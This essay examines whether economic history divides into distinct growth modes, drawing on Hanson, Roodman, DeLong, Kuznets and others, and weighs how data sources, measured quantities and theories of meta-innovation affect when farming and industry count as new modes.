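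That alone is weak evidence. But the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to data that included the earlier surge, and the four figures since 1990 were low. If the model were correct, each result would be independent of the one before, and three in a row above the 90th percentile would occur somewhere among his 14 forecasts only about 1% of the time. A step would also look roughly like a surge followed by slower, steadier growth.

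Roodman concludes that growth may be best seen as episodic after all. A one-line differential equation, which describes how the present state of a system determines its next change, can produce hyperbolic growth, but he knows of nothing as simple that produces a series of separate accelerations. Hanson's curves give the size of the economy at each date, but they don't explain why the state of a farming economy would lead to an industrial one.

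Garfinkel favours steps mainly for reasons that have little to do with growth data. The Industrial Revolution was largely British, while China, with roughly 30 times as many people, made very little technological progress in the same period. That is hard to explain if growth depends mainly on population size. Institutions can also hold growth back for decades, as in North Korea, where the economy may have grown about a tenth as fast as the South's for much of the two countries' history. Perhaps every country before 1800 faced similar barriers, such as having to get nearly all its energy from plants. Garfinkel also cites radiocarbon evidence of separate bursts of population growth as farming intensified in different regions.

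The British case is less of a problem for Christiano. The random variation in a model like Roodman's amounts to about 500 years, so he would attribute Europe's lead over China to chance. He also objected to Garfinkel's list of seven differences between farming and industrial societies, from energy sources to attitudes towards commerce, arguing that seven separate causes would normally change at different times and make the transition smoother. Garfinkel answered that we can see that these factors changed within the same few centuries even if we don't know why, and that some of the changes probably caused others.

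Neither Garfinkel nor Christiano ended up very confident. Garfinkel considers a one-off transition at least about as plausible as continuous acceleration. He adds that someone who believes in steps should probably put the chance of at least one more above 50%, since two have already happened. Christiano summarizes what history implies about another acceleration as "maybe, maybe not".

### Steps that need no new rules

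Better data might show that growth jumped, but that would not prove that the economy had started to work in a new way, because economists have built models in which growth takes off even though the rules stay the same.

The simplest comes from Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*. Their economy can produce the same good in two ways. Family farms use land, labour and capital, while factories use only labour and capital. Productivity rises at a constant rate in each. At first only farms operate, and population growth absorbs all their gains, so wages and the rental price of capital stay constant. Factories become profitable once

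γ^t > (r/θ)^θ · (w/(1 − θ))^(1−θ)

γ is the factor by which factory productivity grows each period, t is the number of periods, r is the rental price of capital, w is the wage, and θ is capital's share of factory output. As long as everyone farms, the right-hand side doesn't change. The left-hand side grows exponentially, so it must eventually become larger.

Labour and capital then start moving into factories. Because factories don't need land, a growing population no longer cancels out productivity gains, and living standards begin to rise. The British and American records fit this broad pattern. Output per hour in Britain barely changed between 1700 and 1780 but then rose 22-fold by 1989. The value of US farmland fell from 88% of GDP in 1870 to 9% in 1990.

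The model's weakness is that it requires factory productivity to improve at a constant rate for centuries before anyone builds a factory. Hansen and Prescott treat this as growth in useable knowledge and do not explain where it comes from. The model therefore assumes much of what historians would want to know about the Industrial Revolution.

Oded Galor and David Weil's unified growth theory, published in 2000, leaves less unexplained. In their model, technology improves faster when there are more people and when those people are better educated. Parents choose between having more children and having fewer but educating them better, and education is worthwhile only when technology is changing quickly. While the population is small, technology changes slowly, so parents don't invest in education, which keeps technological change slow.

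Population still grows slowly, and technological progress speeds up as it does. Eventually education becomes worthwhile. Educated people then speed up that progress further, which makes education more valuable, and growth takes off. Later, families have fewer children, so more of the gains go into higher incomes. The same equations describe the economy before and after the takeoff.

Whether this counts as a new mode depends on what we mean by a mechanism. The equations are the same before and after the takeoff, so there is only one mode if a new mechanism requires new equations. But education and technology reinforce each other only after the takeoff, so there are two modes if a newly active feedback loop counts as a new mechanism.

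Other models do need an outside cause for the change. In one that Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Robert Tamura published in 1990, an economy can settle at either a low or a high income, and Roodman notes that luck helps determine which. The resulting growth record could look much like the one from Galor and Weil's model. Chance can also make continuous growth look like a step. Christiano found that two unrelated exponentials spliced together often fitted simulated economies that grew continuously but with random variation.

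A step is therefore not sufficient evidence of a new mechanism, and it may not be necessary either. When Roodman plots world product on logarithmic scales, with time measured backwards from 2047, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from a nearly straight line. Yet farmers could build up herds, tools and cleared fields from one year to the next, which foragers who were always on the move could not. This would have been a new way for an economy to grow even if growth had never departed from Roodman's line.

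## How the choice of quantity changes the dates and number of modes

Whether growth moved in steps also depends on what we measure. Most of the evidence so far concerns world product and population. Measuring income per person, energy or productivity instead can give a different number of modes for the same history, with different starting dates.

The best-known figures for world product before modern times come from Brad DeLong. DeLong (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, listed population, income per person and total product from one million BC to 2000. His tables imply these doubling times:

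| Period | Population | Income per person | World product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 to 10,000 BC | 200,000 years | almost no growth | 200,000 years |
| 5000 BC to AD 1500 | 1,010 years | 15,400 years | 950 years |
| 1900 to 2000 | 51 years | 31 years | 19 years |

Population and world product both show three modes. Income per person shows only two, because it rose by just a third in the 6,500 years before 1500. In the transition to industry, growth sped up about 20-fold measured by population, 50-fold by world product and 500-fold by income per person.

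The start of farming barely shows up in income per person because the extra food mostly led to more people. Other measures of living standards even suggest a decline. In a 2014 reprint of his paper, Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]*, DeLong notes that men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 inches before farming.

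Hanson chose world product for his model because wealth has grown faster than population over the last century or so. Measured by population alone, the industrial mode has been fading since 1968, when population growth peaked.

Energy use can be compared across eras because it is measured in physical units. Before steam engines, most energy came from food, fodder and firewood, which all need land, so energy use in farming societies would have risen roughly in line with population and cultivated land. Steam power broke this link. Bouscasse and colleagues represent this in their model of the English economy by letting land become less important in production after 1760. A definition based on energy would therefore probably date industry from the late eighteenth century or later. But it would miss gains in efficiency. An engine that does the same work with half the coal makes the economy more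 productive while reducing energy use.

Hanson works out his brain-size series, the stand-in for growth before humans, from two trends. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years. Brain volume, relative to body volume raised to the power 2/3, doubled about every 50 million years. Together they give

(2/3) / 70 + 1/50 ≈ 0.0295 doublings per million years

or one doubling every 34 million years. If Hanson had used relative brain size alone, the step up to foraging would have been about 220-fold instead of 150-fold. A more serious problem is that the largest brain is a record, whereas world product is a total. The record can rise even if most animals' brains stay the same size.

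### How DeLong derived world product from population

DeLong took his population figures from Kremer and his incomes from Angus Maddison, but the income estimates he used began in 1820. From then until about the Second World War, population growth and income per person rose together, with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars, for each extra percentage point of annual population growth. DeLong assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times. This implies an income of about $340 with almost no population growth, and about $420 with growth of 0.07% a year, a typical rate for the farming era. For his preferred series, he then divided all incomes before 1800 by nearly four to allow for the new kinds of goods invented since.

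In the Equitable Growth reprint, DeLong gives a reason for this method, though he jokes that it lets economists "make data up out of thin air". Preindustrial people with plenty of food and land can double their numbers every generation, growing about 2.5% a year. World population grew only 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and 1345, so most people must have been close to subsistence.

That is good evidence that early incomes were low, but weak evidence of how they changed. From 10,000 BC to AD 1500, DeLong's world product grows about 160-fold. Population accounts for a factor of 106, and income per person, which he also calculated from population, accounts for the remaining factor of 1.5. Since the growth in his early world product is calculated from population, we can't treat the two as independent evidence. We also can't use his series to determine whether growth sped up because there were more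 people or because the economy was larger. AI Impacts points out that this distinction matters for forecasting, since a cause that depended on population would now be weakening.

Maddison later published estimates for earlier dates, which allow a partial check. Roodman reports that Maddison's figures for world income per person fall from $467 in AD 1 to $453 in 1000, then rise to $566 in 1500. DeLong's method gives $404, $494 and $512 for the same years. The two series therefore differ on whether most of the growth came before or after 1000.

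Roodman uses Maddison's figures where they exist, but he fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. As a result, his estimate of world income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although he notes that European incomes probably rose after the Black Death. Direct evidence is very scarce. According to Asterisk's *We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It*, one careful estimate of Roman output had only one wheat price for all of Roman Egypt over the century it covered.

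The population figures are not much better. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (Newberry 2023) compared six datasets and found that most were adjusted or copied from earlier guesses. One widely used source based its estimate for the time before 10,000 BC partly on how densely gorillas live today.

Roodman also found an apparent mistake in one of the prehistoric estimates that Hanson had substituted for DeLong's. The published figure is half a million people, but the original calculation multiplies an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre, which gives 9.65 million. Hanson's models each lost a mode when he changed his prehistoric data, so such mistakes can affect how many modes a model finds.

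### Dating the farming mode

Newberry prefers a series called HYDE, in which the population is roughly level before 10,000 BC, grows by about 0.1% a year until the eighteenth century, and then grows by about 1% a year. He accepts that this curve has three parts, but warns that this doesn't show anything special happened where they meet.

In Kremer's figures, the first change comes much later. Population rises only from 4 million to 5 million between 10,000 and 5000 BC, but reaches 170 million by AD 1, so growth speeds up about 16-fold around 5000 BC. Experts also disagree most about the population at that date. DeLong mentions one estimate about eight times as high as the others. If there were 40 million people in 5000 BC, growth would have slowed at that date, from 0.046% a year to 0.029%.

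Radiocarbon dates provide evidence that doesn't rely on these guesses. Larger populations leave more material that archaeologists can date, so the number of dated finds from each period gives a rough measure of population. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016) applied this method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, after correcting for the gradual loss of older material. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the forager population there grew by 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. European populations that were farming or taking up farming in the same era grew at the same rate, within the margin of error.

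If this is right, farming did not cause the faster growth, which may have begun when the climate became warmer and more stable about 12,000 years ago. Growth must still have sped up at some point, because if the population had always grown at 0.04% a year to reach a billion in 1800, there would have been only a few people 50,000 years ago, and our species is about 200,000 years old.

The size of the farming step therefore depends on the comparison. Growth in DeLong's farming era was about 200 times the average for the previous million years. A genetic study that Newberry cites found a fivefold increase over earlier forager expansions. Zahid and colleagues found no difference in growth between farmers and foragers of the same era.

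Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, question what the radiocarbon figures measure. Most of the recent foraging populations they reviewed grew by 1% to 3% a year, fast enough to turn 100 people into billions within 2,000 years. Repeated crashes probably kept populations from growing that large. Tax records show that the Sámi population of northern Finland rose quickly and then collapsed between 1645 and 1655, amid complaints of hunger and scarce game.

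Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested whether radiocarbon dating would detect such swings by simulating a population that rose and fell repeatedly, then drawing 5,000 dates from it. The simulated record showed only the long-run average population. They argue that for foragers, this average depends on how much food the environment provides, so it can't keep rising unless the environment becomes more productive.

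This objection casts more doubt on Zahid's conclusion about causes than on the measured rates. The long-run average rate is what matters for a growth mode. But forager and farmer populations could have grown equally fast for different reasons, with foragers filling a landscape that had become richer after the ice age while farmers raised the yield of their land. Only the farmers' kind of growth could continue once the climate stopped improving.

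Other studies do find faster growth when farming arrived. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compared radiocarbon dates with the share of young people in prehistoric cemeteries, which indicates how many children people were having. Both measures rose after farming began. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* dates the change in growth to about a century after the first evidence of rice farming.

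These increases may not have lasted. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* finds that activity began to rise about 8,100 years ago, peaked about 7,500 years ago and then declined for roughly a thousand years. *A model of long-term population growth* (Freeman, Gil and colleagues, 2024) describes a common pattern in which farming lets a region support more people, growth speeds up, and births and deaths come back into balance within a few centuries. On this evidence, farming seems to have raised the level of a region's population rather than permanently raising its growth rate.

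For growth to increase lastingly worldwide, farming would then have to keep improving or spread to one region after another. This could explain why the review *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* finds farming's effect on growth hard to detect until the middle of the period since the last ice age, thousands of years after people first grew crops.

### Dating the industrial mode

Records are much better for industry, but the choice of quantity still moves its starting date by centuries. The simplest version of the method that Bouscasse and colleagues apply to English wages and population uses the equation

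W = (1 − α) · A · (Z/L)^α

W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, L is the number of workers, and α measures how strongly a larger workforce pushes wages down. The rise in wages after the Black Death gives an estimate of 0.70 for α. With that value, doubling the population lowers wages by 38% if productivity stays the same, and productivity must rise by about 62% to keep wages from falling.

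Their starting date of 1600 for productivity growth is only the most likely one. In the simple model, there is a 60% chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680.

The size of the later speed-up depends on the model too. In the simple model, productivity grows by 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810 and 19% a decade afterwards. The full model allows for capital and for the declining importance of land, which reduces these figures to 2% and 5%. In the full model, much of the apparent burst of innovation around 1810 is a shift away from production that needed land.

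English wages would give a later date than productivity. Building workers' real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 even though productivity was rising, because the population was growing quickly. Output per person gives a much earlier date. Bouscasse's team cites estimates by Stephen Broadberry and others in which British output per person grows slowly but steadily from 1270, when the estimates begin.

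| Quantity | When faster growth appears |
|---|---|
| British output per person | By 1270, the start of the data |
| English productivity | About 1600 |
| World population (HYDE) | About 1750 |
| English building workers' wages | After 1800 |
| World product (Hanson's sum of four curves) | 1730, then 1903 |
| World product (Hanson's model with gradual switches) | Midpoint in 2020 |

These dates are more than seven centuries apart. Some of the gap comes from comparing the start of a change with its midpoint, and some from comparing one country with the world. A new way of growing that begins in a small country has little effect on the world total until that country becomes large or others copy it. World growth can also speed up without a new way of growing, as poorer countries catch up. Roodman notes that income per person in the United States has grown at a steady average of about 1.7% a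 year since 1820. Those figures are not evidence of a new mode starting in 1903, when Hanson's fastest curve becomes the largest.

Even for a single country and a single quantity, estimates depend on the method. Clark calculates productivity in England from wages, rents and returns to capital, and finds it no higher in the middle of the nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. They regard their wage and population records as some of the best data available for so long a period, and their result fits better than Clark's with a separate estimate that farm productivity more than doubled over the same years.

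### New goods

World product is also a flawed measure for the industrial era, because many things people now buy did not exist in 1800. DeLong says he would be very unhappy if he kept his income but could spend it only on goods that were available then. Standard estimates of past output do not account for this loss of choice.

To correct for this, he uses a model in which real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of kinds of goods. He estimates that about three-quarters of world spending goes on goods invented since 1800, which leaves a quarter for older goods, so he multiplies growth since 1800 by four. He admits that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

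Most of the acceleration around 1800 in DeLong's preferred series comes from his choice to start the adjustment then. A factor of four spread over two centuries adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth from 1800 onwards and nothing before. Without the adjustment, his world product grew by 0.62% a year from 1750 to 1800 and by 0.75% a year from 1800 to 1850. With it, the second figure rises to 1.44%. Roodman leaves the adjustment out, partly because goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800.

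DeLong's adjustment for the value of variety affects a test of Hanson's four-curve model, because Hanson uses the preferred series, which includes it. The model forecast 35-fold growth in world product for the twentieth century, and the actual figure in that series was 37-fold. Without the adjustment, it was only 19-fold. The test might still have succeeded on unadjusted data, because fitting the model to those data would also have lowered its forecast.

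The same problem could hide a future growth mode. Suppose people spend 99% of their income on ordinary goods and 1% on computing. The amount of computing then rises 1,000-fold while its price falls 1,000-fold, and nothing else changes. Total output has grown 11-fold if measured at the original prices, but the same change is growth of 1% at the final prices. An index that updates its prices continuously gives about 7%, because it weights each product's growth by its share of spending.

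Extremely fast growth in a new product would therefore show up in measured GDP only if people spent a large share of their income on the product or if it made other things grow faster. A product's first appearance is also hard to count because there is no earlier price to compare with.

In the interview *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, the historian argues that slow growth in industrial economies gives a misleading picture of innovation. He thinks people are creating radically new technologies that will soon produce the kind of growth seen in the fossil-fuel era. Mismeasurement could explain some of the gap between innovation and measured growth. But measured growth would also be slow if the technologies were less important than Morris believes, so his argument needs support from another measure, such as how much work the technologies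 save.

### Choosing a quantity

Comparing modes requires a quantity that measures the same thing in each era. Population does this best. World product does it less well, because it depends on comparing the prices of very different goods. The size of the largest animal brain doesn't do it at all once human economies are included, so the step from brain growth to foraging should not count equally with the steps into farming and industry.

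The figures must also be independent of the theory they are used to test. DeLong's early incomes already assume a link between prosperity and population growth, so they can't independently support theories that rely on that link. For the period before 1820, it is more transparent to use population directly and check it against radiocarbon dates. For later years, researchers can use world product, with and without the correction for new goods. Measured this way, growth in the twentieth century was still 40 to 50 times as fast as in the farming era, so the industrial step does not depend on the correction. The farming step is much less secure, because its size and date depend on a few early population figures.

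The quantity also has to fit the mechanism a writer proposes. A writer who thinks industry began with a new source of energy should look for a break in energy use, probably after 1760. Productivity is the right measure if the proposed mechanism is a new way of producing innovations, and the English productivity evidence points to a start around 1600, when world product still took more than two centuries to double.

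## Innovations that change the rate of innovation

People improve their tools, crops and organisations in every era. If we define a growth mode by how an economy grows, one natural criterion is that a new mode begins when the process that generates these improvements changes. A single improvement, even a very large one, would not be enough. A better mill, for example, would not shorten the time a farming economy takes to double.

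### A higher level or a faster rate

Suppose an economy doubles every 15 years, and an invention makes it ten times as productive overnight without affecting its growth afterwards. In a second economy, which starts at the same size, nothing improves overnight, but a new way of inventing halves the doubling time to 7.5 years. After t years, the first economy has grown by a factor of 10 × 2^(t/15) and the second by a factor of 2^(t/7.5). These are equal when

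2^(t/15) = 10

which gives t = 15 × log₂(10), or about 50 years. Each economy is then 100 times its original size. After another 50 years, the second is ten times as large as the first.

The contrast is greater when growth starts out slow. A tenfold gain would put a farming economy that doubles every 900 years about 3,000 years ahead of its earlier path. An economy that instead switched to a 15-year doubling time would catch up with it in 51 years.

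In practice, large gains take time to spread, and growth is faster while they do. If the tenfold gain spread evenly over 50 years, it would double the growth rate for those 50 years, and the two economies would have identical growth records until the spread ended. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example. Productivity grew faster while people were adopting it, but the effect faded once the market was saturated. A rise in level and a change in rate may therefore be indistinguishable in growth figures for decades, so it helps to look at the process of invention directly.

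A better way of inventing can also turn out to be a one-off gain. Suppose technology A grows at the rate

g = e·R / A^β

R is the effort people put into improving things, e is how efficiently they do it, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. A new method of inventing that doubles e also doubles g, the growth rate of technology, at first. If β is 1, whether g stays doubled depends on how R grows. If R grows at a fixed rate regardless of technology, technology grows faster than R until g falls back to its old value, leaving technology twice as advanced as it would have been. If R instead grows in step with technology, because a richer economy puts more people and money into improvement, g stays doubled.

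Hanson's account of growth within a mode is like the second case, since he thinks a larger economy explores more ideas about as fast as the easy ones run out. Economists have not settled which case is right. In one version of their abstract, Baily and colleagues write that a new method of invention would raise the level of productivity, and that growth would depend on how quickly the economy reached that level. But *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as a sustained increase in growth.

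### Kuznets's epochal innovations

In his Nobel lecture, *Modern Economic Growth*, the economist Kuznets (1971) proposed dividing economic history into epochs, each with its own "epochal innovation". He defined this as a major breakthrough in human knowledge that is a dominant source of sustained growth over a long period and spreads to a substantial part of the world.

Few inventions meet this standard. Kuznets calls James Watt's steam engine a major invention because it became the basis for so many applications and improvements. He says the same of electric power, the internal combustion engine and atomic energy. But he places all of them within a single epoch, modern economic growth, which he dates from the late eighteenth century. He lists six characteristics that set it apart from earlier growth:

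| Characteristic | Kuznets's evidence |
|---|---|
| Fast growth in output per person and population | Almost 2% and 1% a year in developed countries, about 10 times and 4 to 5 times the earlier European rates |
| Fast growth in productivity | Over half of the growth in output per person, even after adjusting for hidden costs and inputs |
| Rapid change in the structure of the economy | Farming's share of the US labour force fell from 53.5% in 1870 to under 7% in 1960 |
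| Rapid change in society and ideology | Urbanisation and secularisation |
| Greater reach into the rest of the world | Better transport and communication, which also made colonial rule easier |
| Limited spread | Countries with three-quarters of the world's people still fell far short of what modern technology allowed |

Only the first two patterns are growth rates, so Kuznets's evidence for a new epoch goes beyond a change in growth rates. He reasons that such different patterns must have had a major new source, and argues that it was modern science as the basis of technology. Science also gained from its own applications, because mass production paid for research, supplied better instruments and revealed how materials behave.

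In a review of Kuznets's 1966 book on the same subject, the economist Easterlin notes how similar the changes were in countries as different as Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan. Before the First World War, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and Denmark grew quickly by modernising farming, food processing, transport and distribution, so modern growth did not require British-style heavy industry. This is a reason to identify the epoch with a general way of producing technology rather than with any particular machine or industry.

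Science may not be what raised the rate of innovation. In his Overcoming Bias post on growth modes, Hanson argues that the scientific revolution had little direct effect on the arrival of industry. He thinks it mainly gave other fields a prestigious example of experts talking to one another, which farming experts in Britain then followed. Kuznets makes the case for science cautiously, saying only that "one may argue" it.

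He also warned that separating one epoch from another is "a complicated intellectual choice", because modern growth continued many older trends and almost every country that industrialised early was already ahead of the rest of the world. He could not tell whether the rapid growth of the 1950s and 1960s came from new scientific potential, from countries catching up with what was already possible, or from temporarily favourable American policies. He also wondered whether space travel was the start of a new epoch or a continuation of the developed countries' outward expansion. The postwar boom ended within a few years of his 1971 lecture, so treating it as a new epoch would have been a mistake, even though it had already lasted two decades.

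### Hanson's meta-innovations

Hanson uses "meta-innovation" to mean an innovation that changes how fast other innovations accumulate. He thinks there have been perhaps four, which led to animal brains, human brains, farming and industry. In his account, none of them raised the level of the economy much at first, but each made innovations accumulate at least 60 times as fast. The first farmers and industrialists were not much better at feeding themselves or building things than the generations just before them, and differed mainly in being better at improving their methods.

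This idea follows from Hanson's view of ordinary innovation. He thinks most of its value comes from huge numbers of small changes, and that even the computer needed scores of supporting innovations before it became very useful. In IEEE Spectrum, he adds that most of these gains come from hands-on builders and users rather than research laboratories, so things improve more the more people use them. If he is right, a meta-innovation has to change what all these people do, and a better laboratory would not be enough. Kuznets gives scientists a more central role, although he also thinks that large-scale use helps improve a technology.

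The evidence fits Hanson's claim better for industry than for farming. English productivity grew faster after 1810 than before, but there was no sudden leap in what people could produce.

The short stature of early farmers is consistent with Hanson's claim that farming didn't make people better off at first, but several regional population records look more like a rise in the population level than a lasting rise in its growth rate. To count farming as a meta-innovation, we would also need evidence that farmers kept improving their crops and methods faster than foragers had improved theirs. Hanson suggests that farmers might have gained more from each improvement because a better seed could open up whole new territories, whereas better shoes usually helped only a little. This is plausible, but it is a guess, as he acknowledges.

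### A new method in one field

Economists have a narrower idea that is easier to study. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches 1957) described the development of hybrid corn as "an invention of a method of inventing".

To make hybrid corn, breeders fertilise plants with their own pollen for at least four years, keeping only the best. The resulting inbred plants are weaker than ordinary corn, but crossing two unrelated lines restores vigour, and some of the offspring yield much more than the original varieties. G. H. Shull suggested this method in 1908. It was impractical at first because the hybrid seed had to grow on a weak inbred parent, which produced few seeds, often in sizes that didn't suit planting machines. In 1918, Donald Jones solved the problem by crossing two hybrids, so that farmers' seed could grow on a vigorous parent.

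A corn hybrid that did well in Iowa might do badly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop hybrids for each region. Good hybrids reached the Corn Belt in the early 1930s but only began to appear in the South in the mid-1940s. Once hybrids were available, farmers could adopt them very quickly. In Iowa, they went from 6% of corn acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Griliches (1960) reports in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that hybrids yielded about 15% to 20% more than older varieties. Breeders could also keep using the same method to develop new hybrids.

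We could reasonably say that corn breeding had entered a new mode, but the American economy had not, because one crop is a small part of it. A field's contribution to total growth is roughly its own growth rate multiplied by its share of the economy. If a field makes up 1% of the economy and a new method raises its productivity growth from 2% to 6% a year, total growth rises by only 0.04 percentage points. The field's share of spending will often also shrink, because its products become cheaper and people may not buy enough extra to make up for the lower prices.

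A new research method could still have a large effect if it spread to other fields. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, distinguish methods of invention by how widely people can apply them. They give the OncoMouse, a genetically engineered laboratory mouse, as an example of a narrow one. It changed how biomedical researchers work but has no obvious use in energy or aerospace. Optical lenses had a much wider effect. Spectacles were a useful product, but microscopes and telescopes let scientists study things no one could see before.

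Methods of invention can be institutions as well as physical tools. Cockburn and colleagues mention the university, which changed how people organise research. In *Economic Growth*, Romer uses the term "meta-ideas" for ideas that support the production and spread of other ideas. His examples include patents and copyright, which he credits to seventeenth-century Britain, and two later American inventions: agricultural extension services, which bring research to farmers, and competitive research grants awarded through peer review.

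An idea can change how people innovate throughout an economy without starting a new growth mode. Romer's examples include patents and research grants, which can affect almost any industry. But income per person in the United States has grown at about the same average rate since 1820, even though extension services and peer-reviewed grants were introduced during that period. Perhaps their effects were too small to detect, or they may have offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, in which case growth would have slowed without them.

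### Timing as a test

Hanson proposes judging a possible cause by whether it became prominent at about the time the growth rate changed. If it was already common long before, its supporters need to explain why it had little effect until it crossed some threshold. This rule can eliminate explanations even when we don't know the right one.

Language is hard to test this way because nobody knows when it began. If it appeared close to the start of the foraging mode, about two million years ago, it could have helped cause that mode. If it appeared much later, we would expect growth to have sped up partway through, but there are too few population estimates for that period to show whether it did. Hanson thinks language helped people pass on what they had learned but isn't sure it was necessary. The rule is more useful for farming, because people had been speaking long before they planted crops,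 so language could explain the farming mode only through a threshold.

Hanson applies the same reasoning to settled life and dense populations, which let people own heavier equipment and share ideas more easily. Some foragers at rich fisheries already lived this way without starting a new mode.

Writing appeared about 5,000 years ago, too late to explain the first farmers. Early writing was the work of a small number of scribes in a few places, while farming populations were growing in many regions without it, so it is also a weak explanation for any speedup in worldwide growth that came well after farming began. Writing came too early to explain industry, unless growth takes off only once enough people can read. To test this, historians would need to state the required level of literacy and check whether different regions began to grow faster as they reached it.

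Electronic computing is the best documented case. Baily and colleagues note that engineers had the transistor and the basic principles of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but that the productivity surge economists credit to information technology came about fifty years later. The delay could reflect a threshold, since firms had to reorganise their work and buy other equipment before computers raised productivity. But if crossing that threshold had started a new mode, growth should have stayed faster, and the world economy now takes at least as long to double as it did in the second half of the twentieth century.

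Computing may still have kept growth from slowing. Baily and colleagues suggest that the normal trend in productivity may already include gains from the digital revolution, so generative AI would have to contribute as much as earlier digital technologies did just to keep growth where it is. On this view, computers changed how people do research and helped sustain the industrial mode without replacing it.

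Hanson's rule depends on knowing when growth changed, but the plausible dates for the shift to industry are centuries apart. It is also too easy to defend a favoured cause against the rule by adding a threshold after the fact. A threshold is more convincing when there is a reason for it, as in Galor and Weil's model, where education becomes worthwhile only once technology is changing quickly enough.

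### Is the idea circular?

If we call an innovation "meta" only because growth sped up after it, then saying that meta-innovations speed up growth explains nothing. Hanson is open to this criticism because he identifies his four cases from changes in growth rates and then infers that some innovation must have caused each one. Kuznets makes a similar inference, though he draws on a wider set of changes.

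Researchers can avoid this problem by identifying changes in how people invent without looking at growth. For example, Griliches could recognise hybrid corn as a new method of inventing from what breeders did. Most new methods of inventing have not been followed by a new growth mode, so the two ideas are separate. Researchers can then use evidence to test whether a sufficiently broad and powerful method can start a new mode.

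Mokyr, who stresses the links between science and craft, asked why the Industrial Revolution did not peter out as earlier waves of invention had. Hanlon (2022), in *The Rise of the Engineer*, answers that inventing became a profession in Britain. In the mid-eighteenth century, manufacturers produced many of the new machines as a sideline, and people with little training or experience ran most large construction projects. Engineers, who specialised in invention and design, held almost no British patents before 1760. Their share rose to about 10% by 1800–10, 20% by the 1840s and just under 30% by the 1860s.

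These engineers produced more patents per decade than other inventors, and their patents scored better on several measures of quality. They also worked across a wider range of technologies and collaborated more often. Individual inventors became more productive after they started calling themselves engineers, which makes it less likely that the profession simply attracted people who were already better at inventing. Hanlon finds that engineers had similar advantages in French patents from 1791 to 1843, but there was no comparable rise in their numbers. Many of the engineers active in France had come from Britain.

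None of these measures uses economic growth, so they avoid circularity in the case of industry. They are weaker evidence about causes. Productivity in England may have begun to grow around 1600, more than 150 years before engineers appeared in the patent records. If so, engineers could explain only the later acceleration.

Even the rise in productivity growth from 2% to 5% a decade that Bouscasse's team finds is a lot to attribute to engineers. To account for all of it, they would have had to produce three-fifths of all productivity growth after 1810. If patents represent invention as a whole, and engineers held between 10% and 20% of them, an engineer's patent would have had to contribute, on average, about 6 to 14 times as much to that growth as anyone else's. Hanlon does not claim that engineers were the only cause. His model of how they could have started modern growth builds on one that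 Romer published in 1990, in which more productive research raises the growth rate permanently. If ideas get harder to find and research effort does not keep up, the same change would raise the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

Farming has no equivalent of a patent record. Archaeologists can see which crops and tools people used, but most of the evidence that farmers became better at improving them comes from the population growth that this claim is supposed to explain.

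## Faster spread or faster invention as the mark of a new mode

Farming populations could have outgrown foragers without being any better at improving crops and methods, as long as each improvement reached more people sooner. On this view, a new mode begins when people find a better way to spread innovations. Hanson's term meta-innovation covers changes both in how people try new things and in how they pass on the better versions. But he argues in a 2022 Overcoming Bias post, *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, that all four great jumps in growth came from better ways to spread innovations, not better ways to create them.

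### Hanson's four ways of spreading innovations

The first jump in this account was natural selection, in which reproduction spreads useful traits. The second was culture, which let early humans copy better behaviour from people around them. Farming then made populations denser and more settled, and Hanson thinks this joined scattered groups into one network of long-distance travel, trade and conquest. For industry he points to European science, by which he means distant experts sharing techniques through mathematics and Latin.

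He is less confident about each successive explanation. He thinks the first is "clearly" right and the second "somewhat clearly" right. He is least sure what caused the two transitions that matter most for economic growth. He thinks the farming explanation holds "plausibly, though hardly surely", and he is even less certain of the industrial one, which he calls his bet.

Even the first case, the origin of life, is awkward. Life began more than three billion years ago, but the brain sizes Hanson uses to measure growth before humans go back only about 550 million years, and he allows that other meta-innovations may have come in between. He treats the first jump as infinite because he counts the earlier rate of innovation as zero, so there is no earlier growth rate to compare.

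Hanson has also explained the later modes in different ways. In 2000 he suggested that seeds and artefacts had once spread among people with little specialisation, and that networks of specialists in particular subjects then took over. He described these networks as a new way for knowledge to evolve as well as to spread, so this was not yet a theory of diffusion alone. He gave a second account in the Overcoming Bias post on growth modes.

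| Mode | Account in 2000 | Second account | Account in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | A land animal with hands and a human-sized brain | Mental abilities for passing on behaviour | Copying the better behaviour of others |
| Farming | Seeds and artefacts spreading through space | Domesticated species that embody innovations | A connected network of travel, trade and conquest |
| Industry | Networks of specialists | Networks of farming experts, then of other experts | Long-distance networks of scientific experts |

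Hanson identifies modes by their growth rates, so the list of modes stayed the same while the explanations changed. The explanation for farming changed most. He had earlier doubted that dense settlement and trade could explain farming unless they began to matter above some threshold.

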